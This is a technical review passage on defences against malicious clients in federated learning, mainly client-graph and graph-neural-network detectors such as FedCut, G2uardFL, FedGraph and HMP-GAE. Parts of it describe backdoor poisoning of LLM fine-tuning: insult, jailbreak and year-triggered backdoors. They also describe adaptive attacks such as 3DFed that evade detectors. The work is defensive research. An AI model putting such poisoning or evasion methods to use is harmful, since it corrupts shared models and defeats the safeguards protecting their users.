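Gu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *FedCut*, avoid a hard cut-off by giving every pair of clients an edge whose weight falls with the distance between their updates:

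$$A_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weight is 0.61 at a distance of $\sigma$, 0.14 at $2\sigma$ and 0.01 at $3\sigma$. Choosing $\sigma$ still has much the same effect as choosing a cut-off, since a small $\sigma$ leaves only the closest pairs connected.

To choose $\sigma$ and count the groups, the server divides each weight by the square root of the product of the two clients' total edge weights. It then computes the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. If the graph has $c$ groups with no links between them, exactly $c$ eigenvalues equal 1. Weak links between groups lower some of these slightly, but a clear gap remains before the next eigenvalue. The server tries several values of $\sigma$ and picks the one that gives the largest gap.

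In the six-client example, the graph has two groups at a cut-off of 0.5 and five at 0.8, because each isolated client counts as a group. Gu and colleagues found the same contrast with 70 honest clients and 30 attackers. When the attackers all sent the same extreme vector, there were two groups. When they sent random noise, there were 31, because the honest clients formed one group and each attacker was alone. When they mimicked one honest client, there were 70. The attackers and the client they copied formed one tight group, and the other 69 honest clients were so much less alike that each counted as a separate group.

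FedCut uses the number of groups to decide which assumption to apply. If there are more than half as many groups as clients, the server treats this as a sign of mimicry and cuts all edges of any client in a group of two or more. That would include the honest client whom the attackers copied, and also the two children's hospitals if the other members' data varied enough to put those members in many separate groups.

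The server then splits the graph into groups $B_1,\dots,B_c$ by minimising the normalised cut:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{c}\frac{W(B_i,\overline{B_i})}{\text{Vol}(B_i)}$$

$W$ is the total weight of the edges that leave a group, and $\text{Vol}$ is the sum of its members' total edge weights. Dividing by $\text{Vol}$ matters because minimising the cut weight alone tends to split off single clients. With the similarities in the table as weights, separating the two attackers from the rest cuts edges with a total weight of 2.24, while isolating honest client 4 cuts only 2.16. After normalisation, the scores are 0.78 for separating the attackers and 1.19 for isolating client 4, so the server separates the attackers.

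Finally, the server keeps the largest group and discards everyone else's updates. It averages the matrix over all rounds so far, so a chance resemblance in one round has little effect. Without this averaging, average accuracy across attacks fell to about 80% when the data were very uneven. The method requires every client to take part in every round.

Gu and colleagues tested nine attacks, mostly with 100 clients, 10% to 30% of which were malicious. The table shows percentage accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage, when 30% of clients were malicious and all clients had similar data. The K-means defence divides clients into two clusters and drops the smaller.

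| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 92.5 | 90.1 | 69.4 |
| Median | 39.0 | 50.5 | 9.7 |
| K-means | 22.4 | 17.9 | 10.5 |
| FedCut | 91.9 | 87.5 | 63.1 |

(For CIFAR-10, the paper gives the number of attackers as 30 in one place and as 6 out of 30 clients in another.)

K-means worked well when all attackers sent the same vector, but not when they split into teams. With four teams on MNIST, accuracy was 43.2% with K-means and 92.3% with FedCut. This is the best evidence for counting the groups instead of assuming there are two.

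FedCut classified 99.9% of clients correctly on MNIST when they had similar data. The main results don't include a separate false positive rate, but with at least 70 honest clients out of 100, it can't have averaged more than about 0.14%. This was an easy case for the method because honest clients with similar data form one compact group. With uneven data, Gu and colleagues report that the model's average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST dropped by at most 3%, but this doesn't show how many honest clients were excluded.

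### G2uardFL: clustering clients with features

FedCut's nodes have no features of their own. *G2uardFL* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives each node a list of features and combines several kinds of similarity in its edges. The features are statistics such as the mean, maximum and length of the client's weights and update. There are 19 for the whole model and 29 for each layer, or 280 for a nine-layer network. Some compare the client's update with its previous one.

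Each edge averages three measures, chosen to catch different backdoor attacks:

- The angle between two clients' models should reveal attackers whose models point away from the honest ones.
- The difference in the models' lengths should reveal attackers who scale up their weights.
- The difference in the updates' lengths should reveal attackers who keep their updates just within a fixed limit. Their updates all end up about the same length.

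The server rescales the measures and treats negative values as missing edges. The printed formula for this step gives a missing edge a weight of 1 and the strongest similarity a weight of about 0.37. This reverses what the text describes, so the formula is probably a misprint.

The server clusters clients using a learned graph encoder, a two-layer graph neural network that represents each client as 32 numbers. It trains the network to reconstruct the graph's edges from these numbers and to form clear clusters, so it needs no examples of known attackers. The network only groups the clients, and a fixed rule then decides which group is malicious.

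That rule can't rely on cluster size alone, because with 50 attackers among 200 clients and ten drawn per round, attackers make up at least half of the draw in about 7% of rounds. The server also keeps a "benign score" for each client, which rises when the client is in the cluster judged benign and falls when it is in the one judged malicious. A cluster's rating combines its size with its members' average score. The highest-rated cluster counts as benign and the lowest-rated as malicious.

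There is a problem with the published update rule for this score:

$$s \leftarrow \begin{cases} s + 0.5\,|s|\,p & \text{if judged benign}\\ s - 0.5\,|s| & \text{if judged malicious}\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the client belongs to the benign cluster. Neither line can change the sign of $s$, and each client starts with a small random score. If an honest client's score starts below zero, it can therefore only rise gradually towards zero, however long the client behaves well.

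The server also filters the benign cluster, dropping clients whose score is in the lowest quarter of those selected and the quarter of clients farthest from the cluster's centre. If ten honest clients all landed in one cluster, these two rules would exclude between three and six of them. This may help explain why G2uardFL slowed learning when nobody was attacking. In training from scratch on CIFAR-10 with similar data on all clients, accuracy was 77.7% with the defence and 81.8% without it.

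In the last step, the server tries to remove any backdoor already in the model. It averages the benign cluster into a model $G^+$ and the malicious cluster into a model $G^-$, then moves $G^+$ a little further from $G^-$.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with 200 clients, a quarter of them malicious, on two image and two text datasets. The attacks began after the model had converged. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted. The first row shows the rate for an unattacked model.

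| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sentiment-140 (tweets) | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.6 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 0 |
| No defence | 98.2 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| G2uardFL | 10.0 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 0 |

Detection was less impressive than these figures suggest. G2uardFL caught 83% of attackers on MNIST with a precision of 78%, and 68% on CIFAR-10 with a precision of 93%. The paper gives no false positive rates, but if a quarter of the selected clients were malicious, they would be about 8% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. Rates this low probably exclude the honest clients that the server dropped from the benign cluster.

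DeepSight, an older defence, caught 90% of attackers on CIFAR-10 with a precision of 85%, yet the backdoor still worked 73% of the time. G2uardFL's advantage therefore can't come from better detection alone. With very uneven data, its removal step cut the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked from 79% to 1% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 44% on Sentiment-140.

The removal step also seems to make attackers harder to find. When Yu and colleagues switched it off, the share of attackers caught on CIFAR-10 rose from 68% to 98%. They suggest that the step makes poisoned models look more like normal ones.

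The defence depends on an honest majority. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 4% when up to 35% of participants were attackers. It was 14% to 17% when attackers made up 40% to 50%, and rose to 78% when they made up 55%.

### FedGraph: comparing positions in the graph

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, apply a client graph to the fine-tuning of large language models. Each client trains about 17 million added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The server draws an edge wherever two updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers:

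- Degree is the client's number of neighbours.
- Betweenness measures how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others.
- Closeness is higher when the client has short paths to the others.

The server uses a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, not a neural network, to look for a group of clients that have similar numbers and make up more than half of all clients. It gives every client outside that group a weight of zero.

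FedGraph starts from the idea that attackers are too much alike, but its rule is to find a majority of clients in similar positions. This works for both graphs of the six-client example. At a cut-off of 0.5, each honest client has three neighbours and each attacker has one. At 0.8, honest clients have none and attackers still have one. In both cases the four honest clients share a position, so the server keeps them and excludes the attackers. Chen, Xu and colleagues show one real graph of each type, with six honest clients and four attackers.

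The rule can fail at a cut-off in between. At 0.6, the example looks like this:

```
1 --- 2 --- 3          4          5 --- 6
```

Clients 1, 3, 5 and 6 now each have one neighbour and a betweenness of zero. They are the four most similar nodes, so the server could keep both attackers and exclude honest clients 2 and 4.

The experiments used three language models with about seven billion parameters each. There were ten clients, usually including four attackers, and all of them took part in every round. Attackers poisoned half of their data with one of five backdoors. The detection results come from a task in which a trigger makes the model, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, give insulting answers. The table shows averages over the five backdoors, in per cent:

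| Version | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (cut-off 0.8, four attackers) | 95.5 | 2.3 |
| Without degree | 90.8 | 5.3 |
| Without betweenness | 84.5 | 7.3 |
| Without closeness | 91.0 | 2.5 |
| Cut-off 0.7 | 85.0 | 8.3 |
| Cut-off 0.9 | 96.0 | 2.0 |
| Very uneven data | 85.3 | 5.0 |
| Three attackers | 64.7 | 6.3 |
| Two attackers | 85.0 | 7.0 |
| One attacker | 32.0 | 11.6 |

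FLAME and FreqFed, two defences that cluster the updates directly, did far worse, catching about a fifth of the attackers and flagging half of the honest clients. These results would be expected if they often labelled the attackers' tight cluster as the honest majority.

Betweenness appears to be the most useful of the three numbers, since leaving it out hurt the results most. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that attackers form bridges between groups of honest clients. But every client has a betweenness of zero in both graphs for which they list values, so leaving it out would have changed nothing there. It may matter in other rounds, but the paper gives no example.

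The percentages also rest on few rounds. They are consistent with runs of 20 rounds, which would give 80 verdicts on attackers and 120 on honest clients for each backdoor. The ablation and sensitivity tests repeatedly show 90% of attackers caught and 6.7% of honest clients flagged. The server would produce this result if it judged 18 rounds perfectly and, in the other two, kept all four attackers and excluded four of the six honest clients. If so, FedGraph's errors are rare but large, like the one in the last drawing.

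With standard settings, FedGraph cut the success rates of the insult backdoors on this model from 44–92% to zero. The abstract reports success rates consistently below 10%, but some rates in the paper are higher. One jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model answer harmful requests, still worked 21% of the time. In a task where the trigger was meant to flip a film review's rating, the attacker's answer appeared in 29% to 50% of triggered cases. The rate was about the same without the trigger, so most of these answers were probably ordinary errors.

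The models' general language ability is also a concern. The model trained with FedGraph had a perplexity of 353 (lower is better). This was far better than the 255,749 with plain averaging, but a working model of this size usually scores around ten or lower on ordinary English text.

FedGraph is weakest against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. If the honest clients are scattered, a lone attacker looks like another isolated node. With one attacker among ten clients, about three out of four accusations were against honest clients. Chen, Xu and colleagues reply that a lone attacker achieves little anyway, since its backdoors succeed only about 10% of the time on average under plain averaging, but one of the five backdoors succeeded 37% of the time. With three attackers, FedGraph caught only 17% of those using a backdoor triggered by the current year. That backdoor then worked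 34% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

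## How does a graph neural network pick out attackers?

FedCut and FedGraph apply fixed rules to the client graph, while a graph neural network (GNN) learns its rule from data. G2uardFL uses a GNN only to group clients, but in other designs the GNN's output directly determines each client's score.

### Message passing

Let $h_i$ be the list of numbers that describes client $i$, and $N(i)$ the set of its neighbours. In a common form of GNN, one layer computes

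$$h_i' = \rho\left(W_1 h_i + W_2\,\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j\right)$$

The network averages the neighbours' numbers, multiplies the client's own numbers by one matrix and this average by another, and adds the results. Training sets the values in the two matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$. The function $\rho$ is usually simple, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The whole step is called message passing because information moves along the edges. After one layer, a client's numbers reflect its direct neighbours, and after two they also reflect the neighbours' neighbours. A classifier can then turn the client's numbers into a suspicion score.

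In a minimal example, each client starts with only a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The network averages that score with the mean score of the client's neighbours, and the server flags any client whose new score is above 0.5.

| Client | Own score | Neighbours | Neighbours' average | New score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest outlier | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.375 | No |
| Attacker among honest clients | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.425 | No |
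| Attacker among accomplices | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.725 | Yes |
| Honest client that resembles attackers | 0.4 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.575 | Yes |

Averaging stops the server from flagging the honest outlier, but also from flagging the attacker with the same neighbours. A cut-off of 0.4 would still separate the two, but their scores are now 0.05 apart instead of 0.1, so small errors matter more. Averaging does catch the attacker among accomplices, though it also flags an honest client that happens to resemble them.

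A trained network can use other weights, such as ones that subtract the neighbours' average from the client's own score. This gives 0.45 for the honest outlier and 0.55 for the attacker among honest clients, which classifies both correctly, but the attacker among accomplices scores −0.05 and goes undetected. The best weights therefore depend on whether attackers are outliers or too similar to each other, which the network can only learn from its training data.

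With more features and layers, a network can learn to recognise both patterns. But the graph can't help it separate two clients that have the same neighbours, because they can differ only in their own features.

### Attention, sampling and depth

A graph attention network (GAT) replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$h_i' = \rho\left(\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j\right), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

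The sums cover the client itself and its neighbours. The network computes the relevance $e_{ij}$ from the features of both clients, and the second formula turns these values into weights that add up to one. The network can therefore give less weight to less informative neighbours. Suppose a client's own score gets a weight of 80% and the scores of its two neighbours get 10% each. The attacker among honest clients then scores 0.59 and the honest outlier 0.51, so the server flags both. The network still has to learn the right balance between a client's own score and those of its neighbours.

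Conventional graph networks need a lot of computation and memory on large graphs. GraphSAGE averages data from a random sample of each client's neighbours instead of all of them. With two layers and samples of ten, it needs data on at most 110 other clients to score one, however large the graph is. It can also score clients that join after training. *HGS-ATD*, which detects malicious network traffic, combines this sampling with a conventional graph network.

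The saving from sampling hardly matters in a consortium of 20 banks, and sampling makes the result partly random. If an attacker has a value of 0.7, its neighbours have values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and the network samples two of them, the simple averaging rule gives a result between 0.425 and 0.725, depending on which two it samples.

Adding layers can also make attackers harder to pick out. Suppose the attacker at 0.7 and its neighbours at 0.1 and 0.2 all have edges to each other. After one step of averaging, the three scores lie between 0.275 and 0.425. After three steps they are less than 0.01 apart, and no cut-off could reliably separate them. *Temporal and Topological Enhanced Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Anomaly Detection* describes this problem, known as over-smoothing, as a limit on how deep such networks can be. Over-smoothing is a particular risk in client graphs where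 nearly every pair of clients has an edge.

A graph autoencoder uses message passing to compress each client into a short list of numbers $z_i$, then tries to rebuild the graph from these lists. It typically estimates the probability of an edge between clients $i$ and $j$ as

$$\hat A_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the difference between the estimated and actual edges. A variational graph autoencoder represents each client by a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. Its training also penalises distributions that differ from a standard bell curve. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) uses such a network to repair graphs in which an attacker has added or removed edges. It trains the network on the damaged graph and passes the rebuilt version to the classifier. To detect attackers, a server can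 instead check which clients the network rebuilds badly.

### Where the training signal comes from

A classifier needs examples of both honest and malicious clients, but the server doesn't know which of its real clients are malicious. It can instead simulate a federation, corrupt some of the clients and train the network on the result. The simulated clients need training data, which a federated server often lacks. Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, list the need for trusted outside data among the main weaknesses of existing detectors. They note that other detectors rely on rough assumptions, such as a fixed number of attackers.

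The network may also fail when the real attack differs from the simulated one. If every simulated attacker works alone, the network may learn to subtract the neighbours' average, as in the example above, and a real group of accomplices would then go undetected. It may also fail if the simulated honest clients all have similar data, because it then never learns that a children's hospital can have unusual data without being malicious.

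This problem affects defences in general. Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense*, write that methods built for specific kinds of poisoning often don't work against unseen attacks. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, make a similar point, especially about several malicious clients working together. A fair test of a trained detector would therefore include at least one kind of attack it wasn't trained on.

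If the server has confirmed a few attackers, it can use them as labelled examples alongside many unlabelled clients. *基于半监督和自监督图表示学习的恶意节点检测* (roughly, "detecting malicious nodes with semi-supervised and self-supervised graph learning") proposes this approach for graphs with few labels. It also corrects for the imbalance between malicious and normal nodes, which would matter in a federation where attackers are rare.

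A detector can also do without labels and use reconstruction error, which doesn't require a graph. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) passes each client's normalised, smoothed update $m_k$ through a plain autoencoder and measures

$$\text{err}_k = \lVert m_k - \text{ae}(m_k)\rVert^2$$

The server splits the clients into two groups by this error. It keeps the group with the larger errors but replaces their updates with the rebuilt versions. It applies this step only to updates that have already passed other checks, because carefully poisoned updates are hard to tell from honest ones.

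Reconstruction error can be used without simulating attacks, but it measures how unusual a client is, not whether it is malicious. The error may be high for an honest client with rare data and low for a large group of nearly identical attackers.

### A graph of clients and groups

Ye, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Federated Learning in 6G*, trained a GNN on simulated attacks and compared it with a plain neural network. Their design is for future mobile networks and keeps individual models encrypted. The graph has two kinds of nodes, clients and the intermediate machines that process their models, and every edge connects a client to a machine.

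Each client encrypts its model and sends it to one or more machines. The encryption allows a machine to add up models and multiply them by known numbers without decrypting them. The machine uses this to average its clients' models and to compress each one into 32 numbers. The server decrypts only the averages and the compressed versions. It tests each average on labelled data, and the GNN receives:

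- the 32 numbers and the selection history for each client,
- the test accuracy for each machine,
- the edges between them.

The overlapping groups resemble those in FedGT, but a trained network replaces FedGT's decoder. One weakness is that all clients share the decryption key, so any client that obtained another's encrypted model could read it.

The simulation had 100 clients with 600 MNIST images each. In each round, 20 clients trained, and each of ten machines received models from five random clients. By default, half of the models were malicious. To make a malicious model, Ye and colleagues trained a normal one for three more steps on wrong labels. In their test of different attacker shares, the malicious models still classified 94% of digits correctly, so the change was fairly subtle.

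The plain network had the same number of layers and width as the GNN. The table gives detection scores as percentages, which the paper describes both as accuracy and as F1.

| What varied | GNN | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious models | About 98 throughout | Fell to 86 |
| Steps of training on wrong labels | 95 to 99 | 88 to 99 |
| Number of clients or edges | At least 96 | 91 |

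The GNN's lead was largest when the attack was hard to detect from the model itself, and it disappeared when longer training on wrong labels made the malicious models obvious.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph. The plain network received only the 32 numbers, while the GNN also received the test accuracy of every group a client belonged to, which is useful evidence even without a graph. With half of the models malicious, fewer than 2% of random groups of five would be entirely clean, so the signal probably came from how far each group's accuracy fell. A fairer test would have also given the plain network the average accuracy of each client's groups. If it had then matched the GNN's 98%, message passing would have added nothing.

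From the tenth round on, the shared model's accuracy with the defence was close to that of a run without attackers. When 80% of models were malicious, or attackers trained on wrong labels for ten steps, the defence raised accuracy by at least eight percentage points over the undefended run. But the study covers only this kind of poisoning. Ye and colleagues exclude targeted attacks and assume malicious updates differ enough from honest ones for a filter to find them.

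### A graph of one model's layers

A detector can use a GNN without comparing clients. *Detection of Malicious Clients in Federated Learning Using Graph Neural Network* (Sharma and Marchang, 2025) turns each client's model into a separate directed graph, with statistics from the model's layers as features. A graph attention network then classifies the model. Messages pass only between parts of the same model, so the method can't detect that two clients have sent nearly identical updates.

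The network was tested on FEMNIST against sign-flipping attacks. Malicious clients made up 15% or 35% of the total and attacked with a probability of 50%, 70% or 100%. The network detected every attacker and flagged no honest clients at any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.9. Excluding the detected clients between rounds 20 and 60 largely preserved the shared model's performance. Pausing between attacks probably gave the attackers little protection, because the network classifies each model by its content.

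The wide range of cut-offs that worked suggests that honest and malicious models were very easy to tell apart. This is plausible because the attackers Sharma and Marchang describe reverse the signs of the model's parameters. One round of honest training usually changes a model only a little, so its cosine similarity to the model the server sent out should be close to 1. If an attacker reverses all the signs, the similarity should be close to −1. A server could probably catch such models by checking this similarity alone.

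Reversing only the update is harder to detect, but Abed and colleagues' voters still caught 91% of such updates with simple checks. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network could detect subtler attacks, such as a backdoor or "a little is enough".

### Following clients over many rounds

A graph built from a single round can miss attackers who stop and resume. *A semantic-aware GNN malicious node detection framework via training-bias timing-sequence modeling* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FedGNC, which tracks how each client's updates and relations to other clients change between rounds. A modified GraphSAGE network searches this record for suspicious changes.

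Suppose an attacker's suspicion scores over four rounds are 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, while an honest client with unusual data scores 0.6 every time. The attacker's average is 0.4 and the honest client's is 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the average would flag the honest client and miss the attacker. The attacker's score changes by 0.6 between rounds, while the honest client's stays the same. A network that receives these changes as features could learn to tell the two apart.

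The same features would not expose an attacker who sends equally harmful updates every time. They may also mislead the network about clients the server rarely selects, because the shared model will have changed a lot since those clients' last updates.

Liang and colleagues tested FedGNC against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks and combinations of these. They report detection accuracy 5% to 10% higher than their baseline and about 3% higher than leading alternatives. The practical effect of such a gain is hard to judge because, among 100 clients including 20 attackers, three percentage points could mean catching three more attackers or accusing three fewer honest clients.

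Participants can also run a GNN themselves when there is no server. In *A Privacy Preserving and Byzantine Robust Collaborative Federated Learning Method Design* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each device uses one to choose which devices to send its parameters to. The GNN receives the neighbours' locations, current losses and connections. It learns by reinforcement, which rewards choices that lead to good results. In simulations, identification accuracy was 15% higher than with a method that partly clusters the devices.

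### Scoring clients without labels

HMP-GAE uses a graph autoencoder to defend the fine-tuning of language models, and it needs no examples of attackers. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) replace ordinary edges with hyperedges, which can each connect more than two clients. The server creates one hyperedge per client, grouping that client with the $s$ clients whose features are most similar, so seven clients produce seven overlapping groups. A client's features come from its update and the network's summary of it from the previous round.

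Message passing has two stages:

$$E = \rho\left(D_E^{-1} H^\top Z\, W_E\right), \qquad Z' = \rho\left(D_V^{-1} H E\, W_V\right)$$

The matrix $Z$ holds the clients' numbers, and $H_{im}$ is 1 if client $i$ belongs to group $m$ and 0 otherwise. The matrices $D_E$ and $D_V$ turn sums into averages. The network first averages the members of each group, then gives each client the average of its groups. For example, suppose an attacker at 0.7 belongs to two groups, one with clients at 0.1 and 0.2 and the other with clients at 0.7 and 0.8. Without the learned weights and $\rho$, the group averages would be 0.33 and 0.73, and the attacker would get their mean, 0.53.

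The second formula has no separate term for the client's own numbers, so two clients that belong to exactly the same groups get identical representations. If an honest client with unusual data belongs to the same groups as an attacker, the network can't distinguish them at this stage.

From these representations, the network tries to rebuild the list of group members and the list of clients that share a group. Its error for each entry is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If a client belongs to a group, the error is 0.11 when the network gives that membership a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 when it gives a probability of 0.2.

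The server also measures how far a client's representation has moved since the previous round. It divides each of the three errors by the median for all clients and adds them, with chosen weights, to get a score $\zeta_k$. The client's share of the average is then proportional to

$$p_k\, e^{-\zeta_k/\tau}$$

where $p_k$ is its share of the training data and $\tau$ controls how harsh the penalty is. Suppose the three errors count equally, their weights add up to one, and $\tau = 1$. A client whose errors are all at the median then has a score of 1. One with errors five times as large has a score of 5 and gets only 1.8% as much influence per training example. At twice the median, it gets 37%. Unusual honest clients can therefore lose influence even when nobody is attacking. An attacker who sends similar updates in every round, on the other hand, benefits from the measure of change.

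The experiments had seven clients, two of them malicious, and lasted 50 rounds. The clients fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (1.2 billion), to sort texts by topic. The malicious clients tried to do as much damage as possible while keeping their updates within a fixed distance of the shared model.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all rounds. FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose past updates point in similar directions. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes on its own clean data. The pairwise autoencoder is a version of the defence that uses ordinary edges.

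| Defence | AG News, Qwen | AG News, Llama | Yahoo! Answers, Qwen | Yahoo! Answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.7 | 89.2 | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| FoolsGold | 88.0 | 89.6 | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| FLTrust | 87.5 | 90.2 | 56.5 | 64.6 |
| Pairwise autoencoder | 88.6 | 91.2 | 59.7 | 66.3 |
| HMP-GAE | 89.0 | 91.4 | 61.1 | 66.5 |

HMP-GAE beat the best of the three older defences in every case, but only by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The paper gives no results for plain averaging or for a run without attackers, so it's unclear how much damage the attack did and how much of it each defence prevented.

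The weights the server assigned on AG News are better evidence of detection. With both language models, HMP-GAE cut the two attackers' weights to about zero and kept all five honest clients in the average. FoolsGold also suppressed the attackers but excluded one honest client in most rounds. Multi-Krum sometimes gave attackers the same weight as honest clients, and FLTrust failed to separate the two groups. The result is clear, but the test had only seven clients.

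Li, Cai and colleagues also report that HMP-GAE reduced the model's uncertainty about its classifications, in one case by 44% compared with the best older defence. A model can be confident and wrong, so this figure means little without the accuracies. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell too, but on Yahoo! Answers it was still very high, at 526 for Llama and 1,062 for Qwen.

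On a few Yahoo! Answers topics, including politics and government, FLTrust had lower perplexity than HMP-GAE. The paper suggests that reducing a client's weight may also remove useful knowledge of topics that few other clients cover.

### Does the graph itself help?

The studies provide little direct evidence that message passing improves detection. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give a plain detector the same information as the GNN, including summaries of each client's neighbours. In the 6G study, the plain network had less information. The tests of HMP-GAE compare one graph network with another, and the hypergraph raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points over ordinary pairwise edges. On Yahoo! Answers with Qwen, the pairwise autoencoder did slightly worse than FoolsGold, which compares updates without a neural network.

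G2uardFL offers another comparison. Yu and colleagues tested it against DeepSight, which clusters clients by differences in their models' structure, weights and outputs but builds no client graph. The table gives F1 scores for detecting attackers, in per cent:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 97.7 | 87.6 |
| G2uardFL | 80.6 | 78.4 |
| G2uardFL without its backdoor-removal step | 90.7 | 94.8 |

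DeepSight detected attackers better than the full G2uardFL on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. G2uardFL's removal step makes attackers harder to find. Without that step, G2uardFL did better than DeepSight on CIFAR-10 but still worse on MNIST. The two methods also use different features, so G2uardFL's better result on CIFAR-10 may not be due to the graph.

A more useful comparison would have been between the GNN and HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that G2uardFL runs on the clients' features to estimate the number of groups before it trains the network. Yu and colleagues could easily have used those groups to identify attackers and reported how much the GNN improved on them, but they did not. A client graph can also be useful without a neural network. Chen, Xu and colleagues caught most attackers in FedGraph with three simple measures of a client's position in the graph.

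### Attackers who know about the detector

Yu and colleagues also tested three attacks meant to get past G2uardFL. In the first, each attacker poisoned a random 5% to 20% of its data instead of the usual 50%, so that its model would look more normal. In the second, attackers added noise to their models. In the third, they attacked only half the time when selected, which makes a client's record less informative. The table shows the percentage of the time that the backdoor worked, first with the defence and then without it.

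| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sentiment-140 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less poisoned data | 0 / 85 | 4 / 58 | 8 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Added noise | 0 / 100 | 4 / 100 | 11 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Attacks half the time | 0 / 62 | 1 / 24 | 7 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

These are good results, but the attacks were fairly crude. The noise alone cut the undefended model's normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39%, a drop that would be easy to notice. The paper also gives no detection rates for these tests, so the removal step may account for much of the results.

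A more sophisticated attack, 3DFed, hides markers in the poisoned model. The attacker later uses them to learn how the server treated its update, then adjusts its next attempt. Yu and colleagues used 3DFed in their main tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where G2uardFL kept the backdoor's success rate close to that of an unattacked model.

An attacker who knew how the server draws edges could try to gain honest neighbours. Under the simple averaging rule, an attacker with a score of 0.7 escapes detection once its neighbours' average falls below 0.3. Ye and colleagues did not test such an attacker. Neither did Li, Cai and colleagues, whose attackers limited the size of their updates but did not try to change which groups they belonged to.

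## How can votes and a graph neural network be combined?

The graph detectors described so far don't use votes, and no published system for distributed training appears to feed clients' votes on each other into a graph neural network. The closest work is in education, where *Improving Peer Assessment with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Namanloo, Thorpe and Salehi-Abari, 2021) uses a GNN to predict the true quality of students' work from the grades they gave each other. Anyone who wants such a system for federated learning has to combine parts that were developed separately.

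### Votes as a graph

The server can store the votes in a matrix $V$, where $V_{ij}$ is +1 if client $i$ voted for client $j$'s update, −1 if it voted against, and 0 if it didn't review it. This matrix also represents a directed graph, with a positive or negative edge from each voter to each client it reviewed. Row $i$ contains the votes client $i$ cast, and column $i$ contains the votes it received.

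Suppose H1 to H5 are honest and C1 and C2 are colluders. The colluders clear each other and accuse H1 and H2. H1 has unusual data, so H4 and H5 find that its update performs badly on their examples. H1's unusual data also keeps it from noticing the harm in the colluders' updates.

| Voter | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| H2 | + | | + | + | + | − | − |
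| H3 | + | + | | + | + | − | − |
| H4 | − | + | + | | + | − | − |
| H5 | − | + | + | + | | − | − |
| C1 | − | − | + | + | + | | + |
| C2 | − | − | + | + | + | + | |
| **Votes against** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

H1 and the two colluders have four votes against them each, so a simple count can't separate them.

### Judging the voters

The server should give the colluders' votes less weight, but the votes are its only evidence of who the colluders are. It therefore has to judge each voter's reliability from votes that may be unreliable.

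It could start with easy cases such as H2, which both colluders accused and everyone else cleared. If the server responds by halving the weight of the colluders' votes, H1 has two full accusations and two half ones, which total three. Each colluder still has four, because all its accusers are honest.

This breaks the tie only because the colluders accused others besides H1, which gave the server a reason to doubt them. H1 would still lose a majority vote, three to two. Even if the server ignored the colluders completely, the vote on H1 would be tied at two each, because the honest reviewers disagree about it.

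A more systematic approach is to estimate the quality of the updates and the reliability of the voters together. Namanloo and colleagues list several such methods for peer grading, based on repeated updating, Bayesian inference or expectation maximisation. In a simple version, the server decides each case by majority and sets each voter's weight to the share of its votes that match these decisions. It then repeats both steps with the new weights until nothing changes.

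In the example, H4 and H5 get a weight of 1, H2 and H3 get 0.83, and H1 and both colluders get 0.67. The weighted votes total 3.33 against H1 and 3.67 against each colluder. The colluders correctly rank above H1, but the gap is smaller than with halving. The first majority decision wrongly convicted H1, so the colluders gained credit for accusing it, and H2 and H3 lost weight for defending it. The second vote gives the same decisions, so the process stops with H1 still convicted.

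Some peer-grading methods also assume that people who do good work are good graders. This assumption is risky in federated learning, where an attacker can train honestly and lie only when it votes.

### EigenTrust

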